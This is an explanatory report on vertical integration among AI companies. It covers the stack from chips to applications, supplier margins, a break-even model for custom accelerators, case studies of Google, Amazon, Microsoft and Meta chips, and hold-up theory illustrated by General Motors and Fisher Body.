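# Vertical integration in AI companies: how far up and down the stack a model developer should go

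## The AI stack and the choice between making and buying

Vertical integration means that one firm owns two or more successive stages of production that could instead be linked by purchases between firms. A carmaker that takes over a tyre factory integrates vertically, and so does a brewer that runs pubs. Google, SpaceX and Apple all train AI models, and each works at another stage as well. Google designs its own chips, SpaceX owns giant data centres, and Apple sells the phone its assistant runs on. Other developers own little beyond their models and pay other firms for the rest.

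Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Computing was its largest operating expense. A developer that spends this much has reason to ask whether it could make some of what it buys, and how much trying would cost.

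### One request, from the phone to the chip and back

Suppose someone opens a chatbot on a phone and asks it to shorten a cover letter. The phone's operating system (Apple's iOS or Google's Android on nearly every handset) controls what programs may do, such as listen for a spoken word or open when the owner holds down the side button. The chatbot is an application that runs on this system. It combines the letter with the earlier turns of the conversation and some standing instructions from the developer, encrypts them and sends them over the internet to a data centre, a building that houses, powers and cools many computers.

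Routing software picks a group of machines that hold the model and have room for the job. The machines split the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. The model consists of billions of other numbers, called parameters. To run the model, the machines multiply the two sets of numbers, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The machines send the words back to the phone as they produce them, so a chatbot's reply appears a little at a time.

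An ordinary processor could do this arithmetic, but slowly, because it is designed for varied instructions, not millions of identical multiplications at once. An accelerator is a chip designed for that kind of work. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first designed for video games. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) dates their use in AI to 2006, when Microsoft researchers showed that GPUs could train image-recognition networks more efficiently. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so several share it, and the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

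Answering the cover-letter request is inference, the running of a finished model. Training comes earlier, when the developer shows the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Both need accelerators. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

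A request goes no further down the stack than the accelerator, but the supply chain continues behind it. Nvidia sells its GPUs to any buyer, which makes them merchant chips, whereas a custom chip is one that a firm designs or commissions for its own machines. The distinction isn't always clear. In 2024 customers could use a TPU only by renting time on it through Google's cloud, but a financing vehicle has since bought Google's chips to lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Neither Nvidia nor Google manufactures the chips it designs. A design partner such as Broadcom can turn a customer's design into something a factory can produce, and a foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, produces it. The foundry depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced kind. *Artificial Intelligence*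 (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, follows the chain further back, through electricity to the mining and refining of minerals.

The AI stack is the series of stages that runs from minerals and chip foundries to the end user. Upstream means towards the minerals, and downstream means towards the user. Diagrams usually put chips at the bottom and applications at the top, so reading down the page means moving upstream, which can confuse newcomers. A company can also hold more than one position in the stack. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call a firm upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they prefer to picture a network rather than a line. Google, for example, is upstream of Anthropic as a seller of computing and downstream of it as a customer for its models.

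### What counts as vertical integration

The standard dictionary definition of vertical integration, from the economist Michael Riordan's *Vertical Integration* (2007), is one firm's "unified ownership and operation" of successive production and distribution processes. Backward integration takes over an input, as when a model developer starts designing chips. Forward integration takes over a route to the customer, as when it starts selling a device. Either way, an internal instruction replaces a sale between firms. When Google assigns TPUs to the team that trains its Gemini models, no outside chip designer can turn down the order or raise the price.

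The press also applies the term "vertical integration" to several similar arrangements. One is horizontal expansion, which means doing more at the same stage, as when a model developer adds a video model or buys a rival laboratory. The label depends on where one draws the lines between stages. Google already had AI researchers, so its 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind looks horizontal, but Aguirre classed it as vertical because Google's important contribution was large-scale computing.

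A long-term supply contract ties two firms together for years while each still owns its own stage of the stack. SpaceX, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. A developer that owns its computing doesn't face the risk that a supplier will cancel.

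An equity stake gives a claim on profits and sometimes a say in decisions, but a minority holder does not control the company. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and has invested billions in it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) also describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by strategic business partners. Aguirre uses the term quasi-integration for arrangements between making and buying that involve a minority stake, a partnership with exclusive rights over a key input, or both. Microsoft and OpenAI fitted that description in 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and had exclusive access to GPT-4's parameters.

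Partial integration, which economists also call tapered integration, counts as vertical integration. The firm makes some of an input and buys the rest. Amazon, for example, designs its own Trainium accelerators and also uses Nvidia's in its data centres. Riordan treats integration as a matter of degree, and partial integration is the usual form in AI.

### Borderline cases

When a model developer specifies a chip that Broadcom engineers and TSMC makes, the developer has integrated into chip design but not manufacturing. Nvidia is in the same position. Early chip companies such as IBM and Texas Instruments did everything from building the machinery to making the chips, but after TSMC was founded in 1987, many firms gave up their factories and kept the design work. It is less clear how much of the design belongs to the model developer. The developer has integrated into design if it owns the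 design and could take it to another partner. If Broadcom owns the crucial circuits and the developer has contributed little more than a list of requirements, the arrangement is closer to buying a custom chip.

A data centre on a ten-year lease is harder to classify. A tenant that installs and runs its own accelerators has integrated into computing but not into buildings, whereas one that rents running machines has integrated into neither. Under Anthropic Direct, a programme that the company began in autumn 2026, outside partners secure the land, power and facilities and continue to manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing for five years, according to Forlini. Headlines nevertheless described the programme as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Macquarie (2026) announced a separate venture in which funds run by Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC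 will own a platform of buildings designed for Anthropic's needs, with Anthropic as anchor tenant.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. On the property-rights theory that Riordan summarises, the owner keeps every right of control that the contract has not given away, so the landlord decides what happens to the building after a ten-year lease ends. But ten years is longer than the useful life of most accelerators, so a tenant that owns the machines inside has nearly everything an owner would want from the site, even though by the strict definition it is still buying rather than making.

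A model inside another firm's phone is the easiest of the three cases to classify, because the answer depends on who owns the phone. In early 2024 Apple was reportedly in talks with both Google and OpenAI about putting their models on the iPhone. In a deal of that sort, either Apple pays the developer for the model or the developer pays Apple for a place on the phone, and neither firm has integrated. Gemini on Google's own Pixel phone is forward integration. Gemini on a Samsung phone falls between the two, because Google owns the Android operating system and Samsung owns the handset.

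### Coase's question

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist if prices direct production, as economists taught, and everyone could buy each service from everyone else. He answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for every exchange. Coase called these "marketing costs"; they are now called transaction costs (Essential Scholars, 2023). One long contract saves on negotiation, but the further ahead it reaches, the less the buyer knows about what it will want, so the contract can only set limits and leave the details to the buyer's later instructions. Coase argued that the relationship then begins to turn into a firm. He thought this problem was greater for labour than for commodities, whose main features a buyer can state in advance. A merchant GPU is a commodity in this sense, while years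 of engineering on a chip for models that do not exist yet look much more like labour.

Coase argued that one giant firm does not produce everything because managing has costs too, and each further activity tends to be harder to organise than the last. Managers also make more mistakes in placing people and materials as the firm grows, particularly when its activities are unlike one another or prices are likely to change. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making it in the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. For a model developer, this rule implies a separate answer for each stage of the stack, so a company might gain from designing its own chips but lose from running a foundry. The answer also changes with the market, since a shortage of merchant chips raises the cost of buying them without changing how hard they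 are to design.

### Who owns which layer

In May 2024 Aguirre tried to map integration across the industry, covering 25 companies, all 300 pairs among them and five layers: lithography, chip manufacture, chip design, cloud services and AI laboratories. The map left out firms based in China. Nine companies appeared in more than one layer. Only Alphabet, Google's parent, was at the frontier in three layers (chip design, cloud and models), and no company with a frontier model made chips or lithography machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared only as laboratories. Aguirre tentatively attributed the many partnerships to the laboratories' need to secure computing for large training runs, along with secrecy, the cost of contracting for research and the immaturity of the market.

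Two and a half years later, the single entries are disappearing. The table draws mainly on TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure*, a survey from mid-2026. "Planned" marks products that had not shipped when last reported. Italics mark entries that have no 2026 source and rest on Aguirre's map or on long-established product lines.

| Company | Accelerators | Data centres | Models | Applications | Operating system or device |
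|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own: TPU | Own, also rents them out | Gemini | Gemini app, Search, Workspace | *Android, Pixel phones* |
| OpenAI | Planned: Jalapeño, with Broadcom | *Rents* | GPT | ChatGPT | Planned: speaker |
| Anthropic | Planned | Leases and rents | Claude | Claude | None on sale |
| Meta | *Own: MTIA, for internal use* | *Own, for internal use* | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | *Headsets, smart glasses* |
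| Microsoft | *Own, alongside Nvidia's* | Own, also rents them out | MAI, Phi; also OpenAI's | Microsoft 365 | Windows |
| Amazon | Own: Trainium, Inferentia | Own, also rents them out | *Own, behind the leaders* | *Alexa* | *Echo speakers* |
| SpaceX with xAI | Nvidia's | Own: Colossus, also rents it out | Grok | Grok, Cursor | *Starlink terminals* |
| Apple | *Own, for phones and laptops* | *Own, for internal use* | *Own, behind the leaders* | *Siri* | *iPhone, iOS* |
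| ByteDance | Nvidia's, where export rules allow | *Own cloud* | Own | *Douyin, Doubao* | *Pico headsets* |

Some entries in the table need explanation. Anthropic's plan to develop its own chip became public in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* describes how the company is using its own models in the design work. The data from Cen and colleagues include a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of Douyin, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China. SpaceX, xAI's parent, bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor in June 2026 for $60 billion in shares.

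TechTalks concludes from these moves that the company that integrates the most layers will eventually win. SpaceX, in the same survey, fits that conclusion poorly. It owns its data centres and has bought a leading application, yet TechTalks does not rate Grok a serious rival to ChatGPT or Claude. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic, which owns far less of the stack and has stronger models. Google, which works in every layer surveyed, best supports the conclusion, but it started on most of those layers long before chatbots existed, so its position is weak evidence of what a younger company would gain by copying it.

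Six considerations bear on whether a developer should take over another stage of the stack. The developer might keep the profit it now pays to suppliers. It could also become less dependent on suppliers that can run short, raise prices or favour their own products. Designing a chip and model together, or a model and device, could improve performance. Owning the phone or operating system could reduce the risk that another company will keep users from reaching the developer's application. However, the move ties up capital that the developer may not recover if demand or technology shifts. It also takes computing power and the time of managers and researchers away from work on the models.

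## Supplier margins and scale: when a custom chip pays for itself

The simplest reason for a developer to design its own chip is to keep the profit that would otherwise go to its supplier. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of what customers pay after covering the direct cost of its hardware. Economists also argue that, in theory, two separate firms in a supply chain earn less in total than they could together. A chip shortage changes how much of that lost profit a developer can recover.

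### Two mark-ups on one product

Economists call the problem double marginalisation and usually cite Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950) for it. American courts were then starting to treat vertical integration as illegal in itself, much as they treated the purchase of a competitor, according to Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer (2018). Spengler objected that buying a competitor often raises prices, while buying a supplier need not. Linnemer's *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) traces the idea to 1838, when Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the price of brass if one monopolist sold the copper and another the zinc.

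Suppose customers will buy Q units of an AI service at a price of P = 100 − Q, and the computing for each unit costs 20 to produce. A single firm that owned both the computing and the model would earn P − 20 on each of the 100 − P units it sold. Its profit would be highest at a price halfway between 20 and 100, so it would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600.

If the firm is split in two, the supplier sells computing to the developer at a price w. The developer treats w as its cost, so it charges customers a price halfway between w and 100 and buys (100 − w)/2 units. The supplier can anticipate this, so it sets w = 60, which maximizes its profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The developer then charges 80 and sells only 20 units. The supplier earns 800 and the developer 400, for a total of 1,200. Customers pay a third more than they would with a single firm and get half as much, because each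 firm raises its price without counting the sales the other loses.

Either a merger or a better contract would recover the missing 400. The supplier could sell computing at its cost of 20 per unit and charge a separate fixed fee. The developer would then pay the true cost of each unit, so it would charge 60 and earn 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both firms better off than they were. Agreeing on the fee is difficult because the supplier may not know how much the developer's business is worth. *Double Marginalization and Vertical Integration* (2021) models purchasing under this kind of private information and finds that the loss disappears when the two sides have balanced bargaining power.

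If the factories could turn out only 20 units, a single owner would also charge 80 and earn 1,200, the same as the two firms earn together. Integration would move 800 from the supplier to the new owner without creating any new value. The accelerator market in 2026 is closer to this case. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of sales in the coming year but that Nvidia could supply growth of only about 70%. Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal year 2028, roughly calendar 2027. For now, then, a developer with its own chip would mostly be taking profit that Nvidia earns today, which is still a good reason to want one.

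### The argument for designing a chip

The case for a custom chip rests on five premises:

1. The merchant chip sells for far more than it costs to make.
2. Designing a chip removes that margin from the developer's bill.
3. The custom chip does comparable work.
4. The developer needs enough chips to spread the fixed cost of design and software.
5. The merchant supplier does not cut its price in reply.

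If all five hold, the developer's computing costs less.

Nvidia charges far more for its hardware than it costs to make. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Hardware that sells for $100 therefore costs about $25 to make. Gross margin leaves out the cost of designing chips, but that cost is small relative to revenue. All of Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and operating income was 67% of revenue. These figures cover the whole company, but data centres brought in about 93% of its revenue, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

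Nvidia's gross margin has started to fall. Memory prices have risen steeply, and the company expects a margin of 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. In August, Kress had forecast that the margin would settle at 72–73% over the following year. Even at 72%, the price is more than three and a half times the cost.

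### Margins that remain

Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips and memory makers for the fast memory beside them. A developer that designs its own chip pays the same kinds of supplier, so its costs will include their margins, as Nvidia's already do. TSMC reported a gross margin of just under 60% for 2025. SK Hynix, a leading maker of this memory, had an operating profit of about 49% of its revenue in the same year.

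Most developers also need a design partner. Broadcom's semiconductor business earned a gross margin of about 67% in fiscal 2025, although its executives have said that custom accelerators earn less than its other chips. The developer exchanges Nvidia's margin for a smaller one, and its savings depend heavily on the difference. For example, suppose a merchant chip priced at $30,000 costs Nvidia $7,500 to make, and a custom chip costs the same $7,500 in silicon, memory and assembly. If the design partner keeps 37.5% of what the developer pays, the developer's price is $12,000. A partner that keeps half charges $15,000, and one that keeps 67% charges about $22,700, a modest saving for a chip that may be slower.

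Linnemer's general formulas for longer chains show the same effect on price. With the demand used above and three successive monopolists, each adding its own mark-up, the final price is 90 instead of 80. Replacing Nvidia with Broadcom doesn't shorten the chain. A developer shortens it only by hiring engineers to do the partner's work in-house.

The savings from a custom chip also depend on how much of the total bill it can replace. Nvidia increasingly sells complete systems that combine the accelerator with processors, networking and software. Its potential revenue from a gigawatt of data centre capacity has grown from about $18 billion two generations ago to $25 billion with the Blackwell chips and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026. A developer that designs only an accelerator will still have to buy or design the rest of the system.

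### The break-even volume

The remaining premises fit into one formula. Let p be the price of a merchant chip and c the unit cost of a custom chip, and let r be the work a custom chip does as a fraction of the merchant chip's. Replacing one merchant chip takes 1/r custom chips, which cost c/r. The developer saves p − c/r on each merchant chip that it no longer buys. If F is the fixed cost of design and software, the savings cover it once the number of merchant chips replaced reaches

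N = F / (p − c/r)

The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages* cites industry sources who put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip, F, at roughly half a billion dollars. Most of that pays for skilled engineers and for making sure the manufacturing process is free of defects. With F at $500 million, p at $30,000, c at $12,000 and r at 0.6, replacing one merchant chip takes $20,000 of custom chips and saves $10,000. The programme breaks even at 50,000 merchant-chip equivalents, or about 83,000 custom chips.

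At r = 0.4, the custom route costs $30,000 for the same work, so it saves nothing and no volume can pay back the design. At lower values of r, every additional chip adds to the loss. The two chip prices are illustrative, so each row below changes one thing in the base case to show how the answer changes.

| Change to the base case | Saving per merchant chip replaced | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
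| None | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| Custom chip matches the merchant chip (r = 1) | $18,000 | about 28,000 |
| r falls to 0.45 | about $3,300 | 150,000 |
| r falls to 0.4 | none | never |
| Design and software cost $1 billion | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Design partner keeps half (c = $15,000) | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| Dearer memory adds $3,000 to both chips | $8,000 | 62,500 |
| Merchant price falls to $24,000 | $4,000 | 125,000 |

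Doubling the fixed cost only doubles the break-even volume, but a modest fall in r can make the whole programme pointless. In the memory row, the same cost increase for both chips hurts the slower one more, because the developer needs more of them, each with its own memory, to do the same work. Nvidia's current trouble with memory prices therefore doesn't help a developer whose own chip is slower and carries as much memory.

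Nvidia's figures allow a rough check at late-2026 prices. Kress described a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, where 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that is about $113,000 for each GPU with its share of processors and networking. With a gross margin of 72%, Nvidia would spend nearly $32,000 to make it. If an equivalent custom system costs the same to make and the design partner keeps half of the price, the developer pays about $63,500. At r = 0.6, it then spends almost $106,000 to replace a $113,000 system. The break-even volume is about 66,000, close to that in the illustrative example, even though the prices are almost four times as high. The ratio c/p determines whether the custom chip can save money, and here the chip has to do at least 56% of the merchant chip's work before it saves anything.

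Volume is the easiest premise for a leading developer to satisfy. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, which would be more than four million GPUs at Portsmouth's density. In the base case, OpenAI needs to replace little more than 1% of them. A start-up that rents five thousand GPUs cannot reach that volume. Design costs may also be falling. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI and Broadcom designed Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, in nine months because they used AI to automate some of the manual work. Cheaper design would let smaller firms build custom chips, but a chip whose r is too low still would not pay for itself.

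### Comparable work

The value of r is hard to estimate before the custom chip exists, and the merchant chip it has to match will have changed by then. OpenAI announced Jalapeño in June 2026 and claimed in August that it was better than Blackwell, as an analyst pointed out on Nvidia's earnings call. By then Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin, for which it claims thirty times Blackwell Ultra's throughput per megawatt, though customers should not expect that gain on every model. A much smaller improvement would be enough to erase the saving. If the next merchant chip did twice the work for $40,000, r in the base case would drop from 0.6 to 0.3, and the custom chips needed to replace one merchant chip would also cost $40,000. A custom chip that arrives a year late may therefore be a bad buy even if it meets every target in its specification.

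The formula also leaves out the cost of the data centre. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the same call that a gigawatt of data centre capacity now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's part is the $40 billion. On those proportions, a $30,000 merchant chip needs another $15,000 of land, power, cooling and other equipment. Suppose that the custom chip takes up just as much power and space. It then costs $27,000 installed, and replacing one merchant chip at r = 0.6 costs $45,000, the same as the merchant chip installed, so the saving disappears. If instead the custom chip draws power in proportion to its work, the original answer stands. Work per watt therefore deserves as much attention as work per chip, particularly when sites are scarce. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in September that the company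 could ship significantly more than its forecast, but that he was not sure customers would have anywhere to install the chips on time.

Huang's argument against custom accelerators is that they are often built for inference in one cloud or for one service, while a GPU can prepare data, train models and run them, then move to another customer. Huang had an interest in selling GPUs, but the point about range is fair. An inference chip can do some research work, since research also involves running models at large scale. But a developer such as Anthropic, which spends most of its computing budget on research and development, will overestimate demand for the chip if it calculates N from the whole budget. A GPU's resale value also belongs in the calculation. If the developer could sell its GPUs for $6,000 each after a few years, p in the base case would effectively fall to $24,000 and the break-even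 volume would rise to 125,000.

Specialisation can also raise r well above 1, since a chip designed for a narrow task doesn't need circuits for anything else. The argument for matching a chip to a particular model depends on this effect, which is separate from supplier margins.

### Nvidia's reply

So far Nvidia is raising its prices despite competition from custom chips. Kress told analysts that price increases already agreed would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, and Shilov (2026) also links the new pricing to rising costs in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia has little reason to offer discounts while it cannot meet demand.

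However, that evidence covers a shortage, and a chip that a developer starts designing now will run for years afterwards. Nvidia has a lot of room to cut its price. In the base case, a merchant price of $20,000 removes the whole saving, and Nvidia would still earn a gross margin of 62.5% at that price on a chip that costs $7,500 to make. So the custom programme can fail commercially even if the engineers do everything right. The developer would not be worse off overall, since it would pay $10,000 less for every GPU it kept buying. But if Nvidia had cut the price anyway, the developer could have had those cheaper GPUs without spending the $500 million. Whether the threat of a custom chip brings the price down depends on bargaining.

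A supplier can also give a discount through finance. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and is lending its credit to one of them for nearly two gigawatts of computing. It has also secured the Portsmouth site, which OpenAI will use, on terms that allow only Nvidia's computing there. Finance that is available only with Nvidia hardware lowers the real cost of choosing that hardware, even if the list price rises. A developer comparing p with c/r should include this saving in p. It reduces p most for the young companies that find it hardest to borrow.

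### Four custom chips in practice

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each spent years developing accelerators, with widely different results. Each reports volume and workload somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Chip | First in service | Reported volume | Delays and false starts | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2015 | Up to 1 million for Anthropic alone (October 2025 agreement) | First chip took 15 months from design to service | Training and running Gemini; outside customers |
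| Amazon Trainium | 2022 | Nearly 500,000 in one cluster (October 2025) | First generation found few users | Training and running Claude; other cloud customers |
| Microsoft Maia | 2024 | No total published | Second generation slipped by at least six months | Running models in Microsoft's own services |
| Meta MTIA | 2024 at scale | Hundreds of thousands (March 2026) | Meta scrapped an early inference chip in 2022 | Ranking posts and advertisements |

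Google's TPU has the strongest record. Its first version only ran trained models. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that it ran them 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs of its day, on programs that represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference. In the formula, r was far above 1. Google had an enormous and fairly predictable workload, and GPUs were not yet designed for neural networks. Nvidia has since added circuits for neural-network arithmetic, so a developer that starts today shouldn't expect the same lead. But Google has built many generations of the chip and trains its Gemini models on it, which is the clearest evidence that a model developer can do its most demanding work on its own chips.

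Trainium had a much worse start. According to an internal Amazon document reported by Business Insider in 2024, cloud customers used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in the previous year. Its second generation became generally available in December 2024, and by the following October Amazon was running a cluster of nearly 500,000 of those chips for Anthropic. Most of the growth came from this one very large customer, which was willing to write software for an unfamiliar chip. Amazon still agreed in August 2026 to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. Even the second-largest custom programme here has supplemented Nvidia's chips much more than it has replaced them.

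Microsoft announced its Maia chip in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that design changes and staff turnover had delayed the next version by at least six months, into 2026, and that it was likely to perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell. When Microsoft introduced that chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, it claimed 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. Both can be true, because a slower chip can still cost less per unit of work if its price is low enough. But the delay matters, because six months is a large part of the time a merchant chip leads the market.

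Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had abandoned an early inference chip after a small trial and then, in 2022, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Meta tried again with a narrower job, the recommendation systems that choose what appears in Facebook and Instagram feeds, and in March 2026 said it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. Recommendation is a steady workload on a vast scale, and Meta controls all the software, so the chip could pay for itself even if it did little else well. This success is less useful for judging whether Meta could replace the GPUs that train its Muse models.

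Nvidia's sales offer some indirect evidence that custom chips are replacing its GPUs. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from other data centre customers, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Revenue from the other customers had grown by 195% in a year, while the totals imply growth of only about 70% from the hyperscalers, which are the companies with custom chips. Substitution would produce a gap like this, but part of it arises because hyperscalers also rent capacity from smaller cloud firms, and Nvidia counts the GPUs in those firms' buildings as sales to other customers. Growth of 70% is also very fast, so any substitution has not stopped hyperscalers from buying much more from Nvidia than a year earlier.

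### Outside customers

Google and Amazon rent out their chips as well as using them. George Stigler's *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) gives the classic account of why that might matter. It treats a firm as a bundle of separate functions, some of which get cheaper per unit as output rises. A small industry has too little demand to support a specialist in one such function, so every firm performs it in-house at a high cost. As the industry grows, a specialist can take the function over and supply everyone at a lower cost. Chip design fits this description well. In the base case, spreading $500 million over 83,000 custom chips adds $6,000 to each, raising its unit cost by half. Over a million chips, it adds $500.

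Stigler also saw a limit on what the specialist could charge, even as a monopolist, because a customer would go back to doing the work itself if the price rose above its own cost. Rearranging the break-even formula gives that limit, with p no higher than c/r + F/N. With the base-case figures, a buyer that needs 50,000 merchant chips will pay up to $30,000 each, while one that needs a million will pay no more than $20,500. A supplier that charges both of them $30,000 gives the larger buyer a strong reason to design its own chip. This limit helps explain which companies design their own chips. Stigler's broader prediction, that growing industries break up into specialists, fits less well, because several fast-growing AI companies are taking on chip design. That is probably because a few buyers have become so large that each can spread the design cost over almost as many chips as a specialist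 would.

A developer that falls short of the break-even volume can make up the difference by selling to outside customers. For example, a developer that needs the equivalent of only 30,000 merchant chips saves $300 million on its own use, and the programme loses $200 million. If it also sells or rents capacity equal to another 40,000 merchant chips, it could charge $27,000 for each, a 10% discount to the merchant price. Each costs $20,000 to provide, so the sales contribute $280 million and the programme ends $80 million ahead.

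The real figure would be lower, because outside customers expect documentation, support and software for models that the developer has never seen. Serving them also pushes the design towards a general-purpose chip, which Nvidia already sells. Huang said about half of Nvidia's data centre business comes from customers who want a complete working system and have no interest in designing or assembling one. Google and Amazon can reach some of these customers through their existing clouds, but a laboratory without a cloud would have to build that business first.

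When chips are scarce, a TPU that Google uses for Gemini is one it can't rent to someone else, so its true cost to Google is the forgone rent, which may be well above what Google paid to have it made. Google also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. This makes sense if the income and larger volume are worth more to Google than the advantage of withholding the chips.

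Outside sales also provide a test of r. Google's engineers can choose any benchmark they like, but a customer who could have bought GPUs and picked TPUs has spent its own money on that choice. The test is weaker for Anthropic, the biggest outside user of Google's and Amazon's chips, because both companies have invested in it.

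## Dependence on suppliers: hold-up, shortage and bargaining power

The supplier's terms are fixed in a break-even calculation, but a supplier can change them after its customer has committed. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and moving that work to other hardware would take time and money. Economists call it a hold-up when a supplier demands better terms from a customer in this position. Many of them regard the fear of hold-up as a leading reason for firms to take over their suppliers, although they still disagree about whether the most famous example happened.

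### Assets that are worth less elsewhere

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a printing press. A printer installs a press and prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The printer breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price, spread over its life, comes to $4,000 a day. Once the press is installed, however, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in even less. The publisher can therefore claim hard times and cut the rate to just above $3,500, and the printer's best option is to accept.

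Klein and colleagues called the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi rent, meaning income that one side can take from the other without losing the use of the asset. The printer can also take advantage of the publisher. A newspaper has to come out tomorrow, so a printer who reports sudden breakdowns can push the rate above $5,500. People who foresee this protect themselves in wasteful ways, such as buying less specialised machines or keeping spare capacity. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally did not.

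An asset is specific to a relationship when it is worth more there than anywhere else. The economist Oliver Williamson made this idea central to the study of firms. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, sort the evidence by Williamson's categories of specificity, and each category has a counterpart in the AI stack.

| Kind of specificity | Meaning | Example in AI |
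|---|---|---|
| Physical | Equipment suited to one use | The factory masks for one developer's chip |
| Human | Skills that are worth more with one partner | Engineers' experience with TPU software |
| Dedicated | Capacity built for one large buyer | Amazon's Trainium cluster for Anthropic |
| Site | Facilities that gain from being neighbours | A data centre beside a power station |
| Temporal | Goods needed at a particular time | Accelerators for a scheduled training run |

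A merchant GPU is not very specific to one developer, since thousands of firms would buy or rent it. The software a developer has tuned for it is more specific. A custom chip is about as specific as an asset can be, because it suits one developer's models and data centres and has almost no resale value. A developer that orders one through Broadcom depends less on Nvidia, but it can't easily change design partners halfway through. Broadcom would be unwise to pay for the work without a firm order.

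Companies can protect themselves with a long-term contract, but enforcing it may be slow. Klein and colleagues cited Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the lawsuits were still undecided, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. The prospect of future business also discourages suppliers from extorting a buyer, as long as that business is worth more to them than what they could extort once. Klein and colleagues assumed that both safeguards become more expensive as the quasi rent grows, while the cost of running a larger firm does not, so they expected companies to own their most specific assets.

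### General Motors and Fisher Body

Their main example was the purchase by General Motors (GM) of Fisher Body, which supplied its car bodies. By 1919 car makers were replacing open, largely wooden bodies with closed metal ones, which required stamping machines specific to each model. GM signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could install the machines without fear of losing GM's business. To protect GM, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6% and forbade Fisher to charge GM more than it charged others for similar bodies. Demand then rose sharply. According to Klein and colleagues, GM came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants beside GM's assembly plants. By 1924 GM found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought Fisher.

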